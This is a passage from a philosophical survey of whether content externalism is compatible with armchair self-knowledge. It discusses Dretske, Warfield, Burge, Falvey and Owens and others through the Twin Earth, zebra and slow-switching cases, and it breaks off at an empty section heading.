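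Dretske's condition also gives strange results in everyday cases. A man eats a modest portion of salmon, knows that he has eaten less than a pound, and infers that he has eaten less than 14 pounds. But if eating more than 14 pounds would make him hallucinate that he had eaten very little, he has no conclusive reason to believe that he has eaten less than 14 pounds, so on Dretske's account he does not know it. A woman with a headache, however, has a conclusive reason to believe that she has a headache and is not a brain in a vat, because if that were false, it would be because she had no headache. Dretske admitted that some of the problems Hawthorne raised were new to him after 30 years of defending the view, and that denying closure had significant drawbacks, but he thought the alternatives were worse.

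One alternative is contextualism, which holds that the standard for counting as knowledge depends on the speaker's context. In a seminar about Twin Earth, it might be false to say that a person knows she is thinking about water, but outside the seminar it would be true. Dretske objected that this keeps closure but makes it useless, because as soon as someone tries to deduce that she is not being deceived, she raises the standard and no longer counts as knowing her premises.

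Peter Klein has a simpler way to keep closure. He thinks the woman at the zoo can know the animal is not a disguised mule, because she can see that it is a zebra and knows that a zebra is not a disguised mule. Dretske thought that claiming knowledge so easily "sounds like chutzpah, not philosophy". His objection is reasonable for the zoo, since a visitor looking at a painted mule would reason in the same way and be wrong. But someone on Twin Earth who reasoned "I am thinking about twater, so I am not thinking about water" would be right. Klein's reply is therefore more plausible for thoughts than for zebras, though it still seems too easy a way to rule out twater.

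An ordinary person may also be unable to make the deduction at all. According to *Self-Knowledge and Closure* (1998), a person on Earth has no concept of twater, so she cannot consider the hypothesis that she is thinking that twater is wet. This may be true of someone who has never heard of Twin Earth, but someone who has read Putnam can describe the liquid there and ask whether her thoughts are about that.

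### Evidence that favours without discriminating

Carter and Pritchard (2016), in *Perceptual Knowledge and Relevant Alternatives*, accept much of what makes Dretske's view attractive but keep closure. They develop Pritchard's 2010 idea that evidence can favour one possibility over another without enabling a person to discriminate between them. A zoologist might be able to tell a zebra from a painted mule at a glance. Zula, an ordinary adult, cannot, but she knows that painting mules would be expensive and pointless, that people would easily find out, and that the zoo would face penalties. Together with what she sees, this background knowledge favours the possibility that the animal is a zebra, and Carter and Pritchard think it can enable her to know that the animal is not a painted mule. Dretske inferred that she does not know this because she cannot see that it is so. If Carter and Pritchard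 are right, his inference was mistaken.

They do not think everyone who recognises a zebra needs this sort of evidence. A child can know she is looking at a zebra without knowing anything about how zoos are run. But if someone raises the possibility of a painted mule and the child has no answer, she no longer knows that it is a zebra. Zula has an answer if she understands why her evidence counts against a painted mule. If painted mules were a realistic possibility at this zoo, she would also have to be able to tell the animals apart by looking.

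Dretske had already questioned whether a person can know that something is false just because it is improbable. Someone with a lottery ticket has almost no chance of winning, but she does not know that she will lose. Zula's evidence about zoos may likewise show only that painted mules are very unlikely.

Carter and Pritchard's proposal is about perception, and extending it to thought creates a new difficulty. Plenty of evidence favours water over twater. Chemists have never come across XYZ, and nobody has visited a planet like Twin Earth. But nobody could have gathered this evidence from the armchair. If a person needs it to know that her thought is not about twater, then closure fails for *armchair* knowledge even if it holds for knowledge in general. And if she needs an answer as soon as someone mentions twater, just as the child needs one about painted mules, then anyone who hears about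 Twin Earth will have to rely on chemistry to go on knowing what she is thinking.

### Dretske on introspection

In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, Dretske responds to the objection that if thinking about peanuts requires contact with peanuts, a person could discover by introspection that there are, or were, peanuts. He replies that introspection tells her *what* she is thinking about, namely peanuts, but not *that* she is thinking about them. To know that, she may need to investigate the world around her. When he wrote about self-knowledge, Dretske did not defend externalism by applying his zebra case to water and twater.

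Dretske's simplest example is Suzy, a three-year-old who has beliefs but does not understand what a belief is. To find out whether Suzy thinks the dog is loose, we can just ask her whether it is. Her answer is about the dog, but it also tells us what she thinks. Dretske says that, in a sense, Suzy knows what she thinks without knowing that she thinks it. He concedes that a critic could reply that she does not know it *as* something she thinks.

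He therefore adds the case of Clyde, whose friend Harold calls to say that he is going on vacation. Unknown to Clyde, several practical jokers like to call him and imitate Harold, and he cannot tell their voices from Harold's. Dretske thinks that Clyde knows what Harold said, because he heard him say it, but does not know that it was Harold who said it. To answer readers who think Clyde cannot know the first without knowing the second, Dretske has Clyde trace the call to a phone that only Harold could have used. Clyde then knows what Harold said by listening, and knows that it was Harold by tracing the call. In the same way, a person could know by introspection what she is thinking, and know by some other means that she is thinking it.

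Dretske mainly aims to show that this view makes sense, but he also finds it plausible and supports it with a comparison to measuring instruments. The position of a thermometer's pointer shows what temperature it represents, but nothing in an unlabelled instrument shows that it represents anything at all. To learn that, we would have to find out what its makers intended or how people use it. He argues for this at greater length in "Externalism and Self-Knowledge" (2003). His rejection of closure also allows him to say that we can know what is in our minds without knowing that we have minds. Similarly, he thinks, a person can remember having granola for breakfast without knowing that the past is real.

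According to *Privileged Access to Information*, Dretske had given another account of introspection in 1995. He argued that it is a kind of displaced perception, in which we learn about one thing by perceiving another, as a driver learns from the gauge that the tank is nearly empty. Aydede (2002), in *Is Introspection Inferential?*, objects that self-knowledge would then depend on inference, and that no sound inference could provide it.

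The discrimination argument is about what a person is thinking. Dretske says introspection can tell her this, but his comparison with instruments makes that hard to believe. Imagine two unlabelled gauges that are identical inside, one made to measure temperature and the other pressure, with both pointers at 70. We can read the temperature from the first only if we already know that it is a thermometer. Dretske says only that the instrument has information about how it represents the temperature *given that* it represents temperature. Oscar and Twin Oscar are like the two gauges. Given that Oscar's thoughts are about water, introspection may tell him he is thinking that it is wet rather than cold. But whether his thoughts are about water or twater depends on his surroundings, just as what a gauge measures depends on its makers. By Dretske's reasoning, Oscar could not discover this by looking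 inward.

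## The person who never leaves Earth, and Warfield's reply

Oscar may know what he is thinking even if he can't discover by looking inward whether his thoughts are about water or twater. He has spent his whole life on Earth, and all the water he has drunk was H2O. In 1992 the philosopher Ted Warfield argued that the discrimination argument does not threaten the self-knowledge of someone in this position, because a thought about twater is not a relevant alternative for him.

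This reply rejects premise 1, which says that externalism leaves a thinker unable to tell her thought from some relevant alternative. Bartholain (2023), in *Externalist Internalism*, calls this the "Don't-worry-strategy". She suggests it may be safer for compatibilists than rejecting premise 2, because it does not commit them to a disputed account of how people know their own minds. However, she thinks it fails in the end.

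Boghossian accepts in *Content and Self-Knowledge* that twater is not normally a relevant alternative, and he relies on the traveller's case to make it one. He and Warfield therefore agree about Oscar, but they disagree about what the traveller's case shows.

### What incompatibility requires

Externalism is incompatible with armchair self-knowledge only if there is no possible world (complete way things could have been) in which externalism is true and people can know what they are thinking without empirical investigation. Boghossian describes a world in which externalism is true and the traveller lacks self-knowledge. This shows that externalism does not guarantee self-knowledge, which is a much weaker result. Similarly, a sober driver who crashes shows that sobriety does not guarantee safe driving, but the two are still compatible.

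In his 1992 paper, Warfield asked whether, given externalism, a thinker must *necessarily* be able to know the contents of her thoughts by introspection. He thought the traveller's case showed at most that the answer was no. He considered the objection that self-knowledge must be necessary in some such sense, but saw no reason to accept it. The objection matters because, if K means that people would know what they were thinking whatever their surroundings, one traveller is enough to refute the combination of E and K.

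Peter Ludlow replied in 1995 that switches are common in real life, because people often move between groups that use the same word slightly differently. Warfield answered in 1997 that even frequent switches would show only that people lack self-knowledge in the actual world. To prove that externalism and self-knowledge are incompatible, Ludlow and Boghossian would have to show that people lack it in "every possible world in which externalism is true".

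Stubbs calls this "a considerable retreat", since compatibilists should surely want to show that we know our thoughts in this world. This is a fair criticism of the 1997 rejoinder. An incompatibilist can use self-knowledge to attack externalism without showing that the two are incompatible in Warfield's sense. Suppose that externalism, together with the facts about how people actually move around, implied that nobody knows what she is thinking. Anyone who was sure of those facts, and sure that she knew her own thoughts, would then have to reject externalism, even if people know their thoughts in some other possible world.

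But the complaint does not affect Warfield's 1992 reply, which was about people like us. The 1997 rejoinder is a fallback in case that reply turns out to be wrong. An incompatibilist who takes the route just described also needs evidence that switches happen, or are at least a live possibility for ordinary people. Boghossian's imaginary traveller provides no such evidence.

### What makes a twater thought relevant

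So far twater has seemed obviously irrelevant to Oscar, but philosophers who use the notion of relevance disagree about what determines it. On one view, an alternative is relevant if it is close, meaning that little would have had to go differently for it to come about. Relevance then depends on Oscar's circumstances, whether or not anyone knows about them. Boghossian's remark about the man who doesn't know that there is counterfeit money nearby fits this view. A twater thought would be close only if there were a planet like Twin Earth and some way to take Oscar there and keep him there until his concept changed, and as far as anyone knows, there is neither.

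Having a look-alike nearby would not be enough to change someone's concept. Bartholain imagines someone who has learned the word "elm" from elms and then moves to a district where only beeches grow. She mistakes the beeches for elms, calls them "elms" for years and teaches her children to do the same. Bartholain thinks that she still has elm thoughts rather than beech thoughts, because she learned the word from elms and is still in touch with people who use it for them. She therefore has many false beliefs about elms. Her concept might change if she lost touch with those people, but few people do.

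Some of the thoughts that externalists describe would be easier to change. Stubbs treats Burge's arthritis patient like Oscar, saying that a situation in which doctors used "arthritis" more broadly is not a relevant alternative for him. This is less obvious for the patient than for Oscar, because doctors could have settled on a broader definition without a new planet or a new chemical. If they had once come close to doing so, the patient might easily have had thoughts about tharthritis without ever leaving home.

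Another of Bartholain's examples takes place in a sushi restaurant. A diner sees a crispy roll pass on the conveyor belt, thinks that that roll looks good, and lets it go by. Five minutes later he sees what he takes to be the same roll and has what seems to him to be the same thought. In fact someone has taken the first roll, and he is looking at another just like it. Some externalists hold that the content of a thought about "that roll" depends on which roll it is. If they are right, the diner has had two different thoughts and cannot tell that they are different. He could easily have been thinking about the first roll again, since it would have come round if nobody had taken it. That alternative is therefore relevant, so Warfield's reply does not help, and premise 2 implies that the diner does not know what he is thinking, even in this ordinary situation. This is hard to believe, and someone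 might reasonably take it as a reason to doubt premise 2 or that view of content.

Another view is that an alternative's relevance depends on how probable it is. To see how this differs from closeness, suppose Twin Earth exists and a secret agency moves one person in ten million there each year, chosen by lot. The chance that it would have picked Oscar at some point in the last twenty years is about one in 500,000. If improbable alternatives are irrelevant, Oscar can presumably ignore this one. But the alternative is close, since a different draw would have been enough to move him. As with the lottery ticket, a low probability may not be enough to make an alternative irrelevant, in which case the existence of such an agency would threaten Oscar's knowledge of his own thoughts.

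*Deference and Self-Knowledge* sets out an argument that appeals to how common switching is in general. If counterfeit coins are widespread, they are a relevant alternative to real ones even in places where there are none. Likewise, if people's concepts often switched, a switched concept would be a relevant alternative even for a concept that had never switched. Oscar could then lose his self-knowledge because of what happens to other people. The argument leaves open how common switching would have to be. Bartholain points out that something can happen regularly without being the norm, as changes of government do in Britain, and she thinks switches need not be the norm to be relevant to us.

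Contextualists, such as David Lewis and Keith DeRose, think that relevance depends at least partly on the conversation in which someone says that Oscar knows. On Lewis's version, speakers cannot properly ignore a possibility they are attending to. Jakob Hohwy applied contextualism to self-knowledge in 2002. On this approach, slow switching is a far-fetched sceptical possibility, and bringing it up raises the standard for knowledge.

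This would explain why the discrimination argument seems so much stronger in a seminar than outside it. But it is awkward for the compatibilist, who wants to tell the seminar that Oscar knows he is thinking about water. By contextualist standards, this may be false when she says it. She can say only that people who are not thinking about twater speak truly when *they* say that he knows.

If the conversation alone determined which possibilities were relevant, contextualism would imply that people who had never heard of switching could truly say that the traveller knew what he was thinking, however often he was moved. Lewis avoids this sort of result by letting the person's own circumstances count too, so a possibility that closely resembles his actual situation can be relevant even if nobody has mentioned it. But then contextualists still need some account of which possibilities are close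 to the traveller's situation.

### Bradley's version

Bradley (2014), in *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems*, tries to avoid choosing between these views. He notes that Warfield considers only the view that nearby alternatives are relevant. Bradley argues that we need only assume something weaker, that the set of relevant alternatives can expand as we move from one claim about what Oscar knows to another.

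Bradley's own target is the argument that externalism would let Oscar work out from the armchair that water exists. Oscar knows that he is thinking about water, the argument goes, so he can know that there is water. Bradley sets out three possibilities:

- *p*: Oscar is on Earth, thinking about water.
- *q*: Oscar is on Earth, thinking about wine.
- *r*: Oscar is on Twin Earth, thinking about twater.

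To know that he is thinking about water, Oscar has to eliminate *q*, which he can do without empirical investigation. But water exists in both *p* and *q*, so to know that water exists, he has to eliminate *r*, and that requires empirical investigation.

According to Bradley, anyone who infers the second piece of knowledge from the first is relying on the faulty principle that if someone knows *p* by eliminating *q*, then she knows *p-or-q* by eliminating *r*. The principle fails because *r* was not among the alternatives at the start. It is tempting because "*p* or *q*" is a weaker claim than *p*, and weaker claims are generally easier to know.

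The same three possibilities can represent two rival positions. Mooreans, named after G. E. Moore, think we know that far-fetched sceptical stories are false. Sceptics think such stories are always relevant.

| | Must Oscar eliminate *r* to know he is thinking about water? | Must he eliminate *r* to know that water exists? | What he knows from the armchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alternatives expand | No | Yes | Only that he is thinking about water |
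| Moorean | No | No | Both |
| Sceptic | Yes | Yes | Neither |

On the Moorean view, Oscar knows that water exists without ruling out any possibility, because *r* never counts as relevant. Bradley calls this knowledge by irrelevance. A similar Moorean view of eyesight implies that people know their vision is accurate before they use it to check. Likewise, Oscar would not discover that water exists by reflecting on his thoughts, because he would already know it.

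If the alternatives expand, Oscar can know that he is thinking about water without being able to know that he is not on Twin Earth thinking about twater. This is very close to what Dretske says about the zebra and the painted mule, and it sounds just as odd. A contextualist can explain the oddness by saying that the standard for knowledge rises halfway through the sentence, which Bradley also leaves open.

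Bradley shows that a compatibilist can hold a consistent position without deciding what determines relevance. But his framework gives no reason to think that *r* is irrelevant when the question is what Oscar is thinking, and a sceptic who includes *r* from the start makes no logical mistake. To argue against her, a compatibilist has to return to closeness, probability or the standards of conversation. Bradley also accepts that we can understand slow switching as making *r* relevant, so his approach does not by itself protect the traveller's self-knowledge.

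### Is a twater thought an alternative at all?

Simon Dierig makes a more basic objection to Boghossian. He uses a thought experiment to argue that having a twater thought is not an alternative to having a water thought, and so cannot be a relevant alternative. An alternative has to be incompatible with what the person believes, but someone who had both concepts could presumably think that water is wet and that twater is wet at the same time. If so, having the twater thought would not make it false that she was thinking that water is wet, and she would not have to rule it out.

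An obvious way to repair the argument is to make the alternative having a twater thought *instead of* a water thought, which really is incompatible with having a water thought. Dierig also considers revised versions of the argument. He objects that either the usual support for one of their premises fails or having a twater thought instead of a water thought is not a relevant alternative. Mahmoud Morvarid replied that Dierig's objection fails even against Boghossian's original argument, and that his criticism of a revised version is misconceived.

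Goldman's examples suggest, as Morvarid argues, that the original argument survives. Sam could have met Judy and Trudy together, and a façade could stand next to a real barn. Trudy still threatens Sam's knowledge that he is looking at Judy, because she might have been there in Judy's place. It is natural to read Boghossian the same way, particularly because he imagines a traveller who loses his old concept whenever he acquires the new one, and so could not think about both liquids at once. Dierig's objection is useful mainly because it forces the incompatibilist to state the alternative properly, but she still has to show that this alternative is relevant to Oscar.

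### Descartes and the demon

Sanford Goldberg thinks that a reply like Warfield's may concede too much. In the second of his *Meditations*, Descartes supposes that a powerful demon is deceiving him about the external world, and finds that he can still know what he is thinking. Many people share the intuition that doubts about the external world could not take this knowledge away. But Warfield's reply protects Oscar's self-knowledge only if twater is irrelevant to him, which depends on the external world.

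Suppose that the secret agency began its work in Oscar's town and nearly chose him. He could then fail to know what he was thinking, even though his thoughts, brain and drinking water were unchanged. He would still be *right* about what he was thinking. Henry can lose his knowledge of barns in the same way, by driving into the wrong district. Most people expect knowledge of their own present thoughts to be more secure than that, which is a large part of why a conflict between externalism and self-knowledge seemed so worrying. If this security is part of what we mean by self-knowledge, then K does imply that people would know their thoughts whatever their surroundings, and Warfield's point about possible worlds no longer answers Boghossian.

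Contextualism makes self-knowledge fragile in another way. If Descartes sat by his fire and seriously considered whether the demon had filled the rivers with some other liquid, that alone might make it false, in that context, to say that he knew what he was thinking, even if he were nowhere near a Twin Earth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to defend the Cartesian intuition. Whether we can correctly say that someone knows *what* something is can depend on the purpose at hand. A guest may know what she is drinking well enough to ask for another glass, but not well enough to win a blind tasting. Similarly, Oscar does not know what he is thinking if the purpose is to distinguish water thoughts from twater thoughts. But if a sceptic challenges him to name one truth of which he is certain, he can offer the judgement that he is thinking, with this very thought, that water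 is wet, because making this judgement is enough to make it true.

That answers the sceptic's challenge, but Twin Oscar could answer it in the same words while expressing a different thought. The reply ensures that whatever the speaker judges is true. Goldberg's objection, however, was about knowing what one is thinking, so someone who finds it persuasive will probably want more.

Parent (2024), in *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, notes that he and Goldberg have both suggested that a self-verifying judgement might count as knowledge if the thinker is aware, as she makes it, that it is self-verifying. Such a judgement is true because the thinker makes it. Oscar could have this awareness on either planet, so his knowledge would not depend on where he lived. But the traveller could have it too, even though twater thoughts are a relevant alternative for him and he cannot tell them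 from water thoughts. If this awareness is enough for him to know what he is thinking, premise 2 is false.

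## The traveller moved between Earth and Twin Earth, and the reply of Falvey and Owens

Warfield's reply works for people who stay on Earth, but not for someone who moves between the two planets. Stubbs calls this traveller Slow-Switching Sally. She was born on Earth and thinks she has always lived there, but someone regularly takes her to Twin Earth and back without her noticing. She might spend seven months on Earth, then thirteen on Twin Earth, and so on for decades. For Sally, a thought about twater is a relevant alternative to a thought about water, so her case tests premise 2.

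Each stay has to be long. If Sally spent only an afternoon on Twin Earth and said "That's water" about a glass of twater, she would be using the concept she had brought from Earth, and she would be wrong. Most externalists think that after a long enough stay her word "water" would come to express the concept of twater, though they cannot say how long this would take. Some think this would happen because twater would now be the usual cause of her "water" thoughts, others because she would now belong to a community whose word "water" referred to twater.

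Moya, in *Externalism, Inclusion, and Knowledge of Content*, doubts that her concept would change at all. He imagines that he owns a diamond and that a thief swaps it for a zircon that looks just like it. The zircon now causes the thoughts he expresses with the word "diamond", but those thoughts are surely still about diamonds, so his belief that he owns one is now false. Moya thinks the same would be true if he had just moved to a country where, unknown to him, people called zircons "diamonds". He would still use the word to mean what it meant where he grew up.

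By the same reasoning, Sally would go on thinking about water on either planet, and twater thoughts would not be relevant alternatives even for her. This is plausible for her first few years of travelling, as it was for the speaker who moves to a district of beeches and calls them "elms". It is less plausible once Sally has spent half her life on Twin Earth and learned much of what she knows about "water" there. Burge, Falvey and Owens all grant that her thoughts change, but argue that she still knows what they are.

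### One concept or two

Philosophers tell Sally's story in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* treats conceptual replacement as the default. On this reading, Sally's concept of twater replaces her concept of water, so after a long stay on Twin Earth she can no longer think about water. On the other reading, conceptual addition, she keeps her old concept and gains a new one, although she cannot tell them apart and uses the same word for both.

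Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, points out that Boghossian called addition "a lot more interesting" but assumed replacement. Burge, who invented the story, later wrote that he had always taken both concepts to remain, and Kraay agrees with him. Gibbons observed that it is easy to see how contact with a new liquid could give someone a new concept, but much harder to see how it could take away an old one. Burge adds that concepts are abilities, and people do not generally lose an ability by moving, especially if they still have a use for it, as Sally does for the concept of water whenever she remembers her childhood on Earth.

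Peter Ludlow holds that the old contents must fade as Sally settles into her new surroundings and community. de Sá Pereira (2016), in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*, also favours replacement. He argues that Sally means by "water" whatever the experts around her mean, and that experts on Twin Earth, asked what the word refers to, would all say twater rather than "water or twater". This is a good reason to think that her word means twater when she orders a drink there, but a weaker reason to think that she can no longer remember the lake she swam in as a child. Kraay admits that the evidence does not settle which view is right, but he prefers addition because replacement would leave Sally unable to remember her earlier thoughts about water.

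The discrimination argument works on both readings, but in different ways. If the new concept replaces the old, the relevant alternative for Sally on Earth is that she might now have been on Twin Earth, thinking about twater. If she has both concepts, she could have a twater thought while still on Earth, perhaps by remembering a swim on Twin Earth. It is then unclear what makes a particular thought a water thought or a twater thought. Boghossian, whom Mulnix quotes on this, did not think it could simply be the planet she was on, and saw no other obvious difference. One candidate is where the thought came from, since a memory of a swim in twater would be about twater wherever she had it.

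### Judgements that make themselves true

Burge replied in 1988 that Sally cannot be wrong about what she is thinking, because she thinks the thought in judging that she is thinking it. To judge "I am thinking that water is wet", she has to think that water is wet, which makes the judgement true. On Twin Earth she would use the same words to judge that she was thinking that *twater* is wet, and this judgement would be true for the same reason. Burge compares such judgements to Descartes's *cogito*, "I think", which is also true whenever someone thinks it.

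Sally's judgement about what she is thinking contains the thought itself, so whatever fixes the content of the thought also fixes the content of the judgement. Burge writes that the content of the judgement is "logically locked" onto the content of the thought. Sally therefore doesn't have to pick out her thought from several candidates or compare it with any other, and if a near-identical thought took its place, her judgement would change too.

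This works only for judgements about what Sally is thinking at this moment, not for judgements about what she believes, wants or fears. Boghossian pointed out that someone can judge that she fears that writing requires concentration without actually fearing it. André Gallois offered a counterexample to Burge, which Stubbs discusses, in which a dogmatic psychoanalyst convinces a patient that he thinks his mother does not love him, when he does not think so. Sarah Sawyer replied that the patient is ascribing a lasting attitude to himself. He does have the passing thought that his mother does not love him, because he has to think it to make the judgement.

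The judgement also has to state the content of the thought it is about, as "I am thinking that water is wet" does. Kraay takes an example from Rockney Jacobsen, "I assert what Kant asserted", which refers to a content without stating it. The speaker may have misunderstood Kant, so the sentence could be false even though it is about what she is asserting now.

The discrimination argument concerns only the content of Sally's present thoughts, so these limits do not weaken Burge's reply to it. But an incompatibilist can accept that Sally's judgement is bound to be true and still deny that it is knowledge. To answer this, a compatibilist has to explain why failing to tell two thoughts apart is less damaging to knowledge than failing to tell a barn from a façade.

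### What Sally would have believed

Falvey and Owens argued in 1994 that the discrimination argument relies on the evidence test. Henry fails both that test and the tracking test, but the two tests give different results for Sally.

Suppose she is on Earth and believes that she is thinking that water is wet. To apply the evidence test, we check whether her evidence is compatible with her thinking about twater instead. If her evidence is how the thought strikes her, it is compatible, because a twater thought would strike her the same way. So she does not know what she is thinking.

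The tracking test depends on what Sally would have believed if she had been thinking about twater instead. She would have used the concept of twater in her judgement as well as in her thought, so she would have believed, correctly, that she was thinking that twater is wet. She would not have believed that she was thinking about water. Her belief changes along with her thought, unlike Henry's, which can stay the same when the facts change.

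Someone can pass the tracking test and still lack knowledge for another reason, so passing it does not prove that Sally knows what she is thinking. But if Henry lacks knowledge because he fails this test, his case gives us no reason to deny that Sally knows what she is thinking.

Brian McLaughlin and Michael Tye reached the same verdict in 1998 without giving up the evidence test. According to Stubbs, they suggested that we could identify Sally's evidence by what it causes instead of by how it feels. A water thought causes her to believe that she is thinking about water, and a twater thought causes her to believe that she is thinking about twater. If this makes them different pieces of evidence, then the evidence she has on Earth is incompatible with her thinking about twater, and she passes the evidence test too. But this is a strange notion of evidence, because evidence normally helps people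 decide what to believe, and here the two pieces differ only in the beliefs they lead to.

Moya argues that Sally fails even if what matters is what she would have believed. On his view, if her thought had been about twater, she would still have mistakenly thought that it had the content her actual thought has. But to make this mistake she would have to judge on Twin Earth that she was thinking that *water* is wet, and she would not. She might well judge, mistakenly, that she was thinking the same thing as she had thought a year earlier on Earth, but that mistake would be about how two thoughts compare.

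### Comparing two thoughts

Falvey and Owens accept that Sally would make this mistake. They distinguish knowing the content of a thought from having comparative knowledge of content. A person knows the content of her thought if she knows what she is thinking directly, without relying on observations of her surroundings. She has comparative knowledge of content if she can know in the same direct way whether any two of her thoughts have the same content. They hold that people have the first kind of knowledge, but that they lack the second whether or not externalism is true.

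Suppose Sally makes 1,000 judgements over the years in the words "I am thinking that water is wet", 600 of them on Earth and 400 on Twin Earth. We can ignore the periods after each move when her concept is still changing, and assume that on each planet she is thinking about the local liquid. All 1,000 judgements are then true.

Suppose we pick two of these occasions at random and ask Sally whether she was thinking the same thing both times. She always says yes. The chance that both occasions were on Earth is 0.6², or 0.36, and the chance that both were on Twin Earth is 0.4², or 0.16. So she is right about 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. If she had made 900 of the judgements on Earth, she would be right about 82 per cent of the time, though she would be no better at comparing her thoughts.

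Henry could do just as badly at comparing. Suppose he points at 1,000 buildings that look like barns from the road, 600 of them barns and 400 of them façades. If we ask him whether two of them are the same kind of thing, he too will always say yes.

| | Sally | Henry |
|---|---|---|
| What each judges 1,000 times | "I am thinking that water is wet" | "There is a barn over there" |
| False judgements | 0 | 400 |
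| Correct answers about whether two cases are the same | About 52% | About 52% |

Neither Henry nor Sally can tell the two kinds of case apart, but only Henry is liable to make mistakes about individual cases. Falvey and Owens can say that he lacks knowledge because of this liability. An incompatibilist can say that he lacks it because he cannot tell barns from façades, and that Sally, who has a similar inability, lacks it too. Since Henry has both failings, we cannot decide between these explanations from his case alone.

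Falvey and Owens use pairs of words such as "cilantro" and "coriander", which name the same herb, to show that people lack comparative knowledge even without travelling. A cook might know both words without realising that they name the same herb. She thinks that cilantro goes well with lime, and later that coriander goes well with lime, and takes these to be different thoughts. If they are the same thought, she knows what she is thinking each time but does not know that she has thought the same thing twice.

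Moya considers this "too cheap a victory" over the incompatibilist. In his example, Andrew thinks that "physician" means the same as "physicist", so he takes "Mary is a physician" and "Mary is a doctor" to express different thoughts. Moya thinks that Andrew does have two different thoughts and is right to believe so. This is convincing for Andrew, who has misunderstood a word, but less so for the cook, who may understand both words perfectly well. Someone could still say that she has two ways of thinking about one herb, and that this is enough to give her two thoughts.

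Even if Falvey and Owens are right about the cook, her mistake is the opposite of Sally's, because she takes one thing for two and Sally takes two things for one. Taking one thing for two often leaves knowledge intact. For example, an ancient astronomer could know that he was looking at Hesperus, the evening star, without realising that it was also Phosphorus, the morning star. Taking two things for one is more worrying, because it is what Sam does when he mixes up Judy and Trudy. So the cook's case shows that people can lack comparative knowledge, but not that Sally's way of lacking it is harmless. To show that it is harmless, Falvey and Owens have to rely on the fact that Sam's confusion leads him to call Trudy "Judy", whereas Sally's never leads her to misreport a present thought.

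Boghossian requires more of self-knowledge than this. He applies to thoughts Michael Dummett's idea that someone who attaches a meaning to each of two words must know whether the meanings are the same. Moya agrees that self-knowledge needs something of this kind, but he thinks it is too much to ask that Sally, who has no idea that she has been travelling, be able to identify her water thoughts as water thoughts and her twater thoughts as twater thoughts. He calls that strong discrimination. He requires only weak discrimination, which means that she must not take the two to be thoughts of the same type. Sally fails even this, because if she has both concepts, she could think a water thought and a twater thought moments apart and still take them to be the same.

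Moya supports this requirement with another example. On Twin Earth a thirsty traveller thinks "Water will quench my thirst", correctly reports that thought to himself, and adds, falsely, "I thought the same thing two years ago." Moya finds it hard to believe that the report is knowledge when this mistake accompanies it, and arbitrary to say that it would have been knowledge if the traveller had not made the comparison. But Falvey and Owens can say that the traveller knows what he is thinking whether or not he makes the comparison, and that if he makes it, he is simply wrong about the past. Someone who correctly says that it is raining does not lose that knowledge by adding, wrongly, that it rained on the same day last year.

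### A thought that has just occurred

Boghossian's main objection to Burge is that most of our judgements about our own thoughts do not make themselves true. For example, someone thinks that writing requires concentration and, a moment later, knows without effort that she thought this. Because the thought was already over, judging that she had it could not make the judgement true. Burge's self-verifying judgements are certain to be true, but that does not explain how she knows about her earlier thought.

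Burge has conceded that the special features of his examples depend on the present tense. The best reply to Boghossian is therefore to explain why the later judgement is reliable without claiming that it verifies itself. Gibbons gave such an explanation in 1996. On his account, a thought causes the person to believe that she has had it, and the belief gets its content from the thought. This involves two mental events, whereas Burge's examples involve only one. When Sally thinks that water is wet and then believes that this is what she thought, her belief is true because it comes from the thought and uses the same concept.

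This also answers Mulnix's question of how a traveller with both concepts could choose the right one. Suppose Sally is on Earth, remembers a swim on Twin Earth, and has a thought about twater. If she had to choose a concept for reporting this thought, she couldn't tell which was correct. On Gibbons's account she doesn't have to choose, because the thought supplies the concept. Similarly, a photocopier can accurately copy two nearly identical documents without being able to tell them apart.

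Sally's belief about a thought she has just had can therefore pass the tracking test. If the thought had been about twater, it would have caused her to believe she had just had a thought about twater. Her concepts change over months or years, so they will not change in the moment between the thought and the belief. She could still be wrong because she was distracted or misremembered, but so could someone who had never left Earth.

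Gibbons's account also leaves a gap that is unrelated to confusing water and twater. Kraay quotes him as saying that inherited content explains how a person knows *what* she believes, but not how she knows that she *believes* it.

### What prompts the judgement

Burge explains why Sally's judgement will be true once she makes it, but not why she makes it. Stubbs calls this the "no provenance" objection. Presumably she should judge that she is thinking that water is wet because she is thinking it. But Stubbs believes that thoughts, unlike pains, do not feel like anything. If he is right, it is hard to see how having a thought could make her aware of it. Gibbons holds that the thought causes the belief, but this does not remove the difficulty, because a thought might cause a belief just as a blow to the head might, without giving the person any reason to hold it.

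Several philosophers have tried to fill this gap by arguing that a conscious thought can itself be a person's reason for saying that she has it. *Peacocke on self-knowledge, consciousness, and concept-possession* describes Christopher Peacocke's example of someone who is asked who he believes was Prime Minister in 1956. A name comes back to him, he consciously judges that this person held the office, and he says what he believes on the basis of that judgement. The question prompts him to speak, but he does not also have to inspect his mind to answer it.

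McHugh (2008), in *Self-Knowledge in Consciousness*, similarly argues that having a conscious thought with a certain content can be enough to give a person a reason to judge that she is having a thought with that content, without any further inner experience of the thought. Sawyer (2019), in *Concepts, Conceptions and Self-Knowledge*, likewise holds that a report of a thought gets its warrant from the conscious thought on which the person bases it. Sawyer counts a thought as conscious if the person is currently thinking it. This definition helps with Stubbs's worry about feelings, since a thought could be conscious in this sense and still not feel like anything.

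McHugh also explains why such reports are unusually secure. A person could easily be wrong about whether it is windy outside, but only something much stranger, such as a serious cognitive defect, could make her wrong about whether she is judging that it is windy. Even if she were a brain in a vat, her beliefs about her thoughts would match her thoughts. McHugh says this makes mistakes unlikely but not impossible, so his view allows for the ordinary lapses that Burge's self-verifying judgements exclude.

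If Sally's reason is the thought itself, she has a different reason on each planet. Her reason on Earth is then incompatible with her thinking about twater, so she passes the evidence test. An incompatibilist will object that this is too generous, since we could equally say that Henry's reason is that he sees a barn, and he would then pass too. The comparison is fair, but Henry would still fail the tracking test and Sally would still pass it.

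Stubbs points out that internalists also have to explain what prompts these judgements. Even if the content of Sally's thoughts depended only on what went on inside her, we would still have to explain how she notices that she is having them. So the difficulty shows that Burge's account of self-knowledge is incomplete, but gives no reason to think that externalism is false.

### Whether guaranteed truth is too cheap

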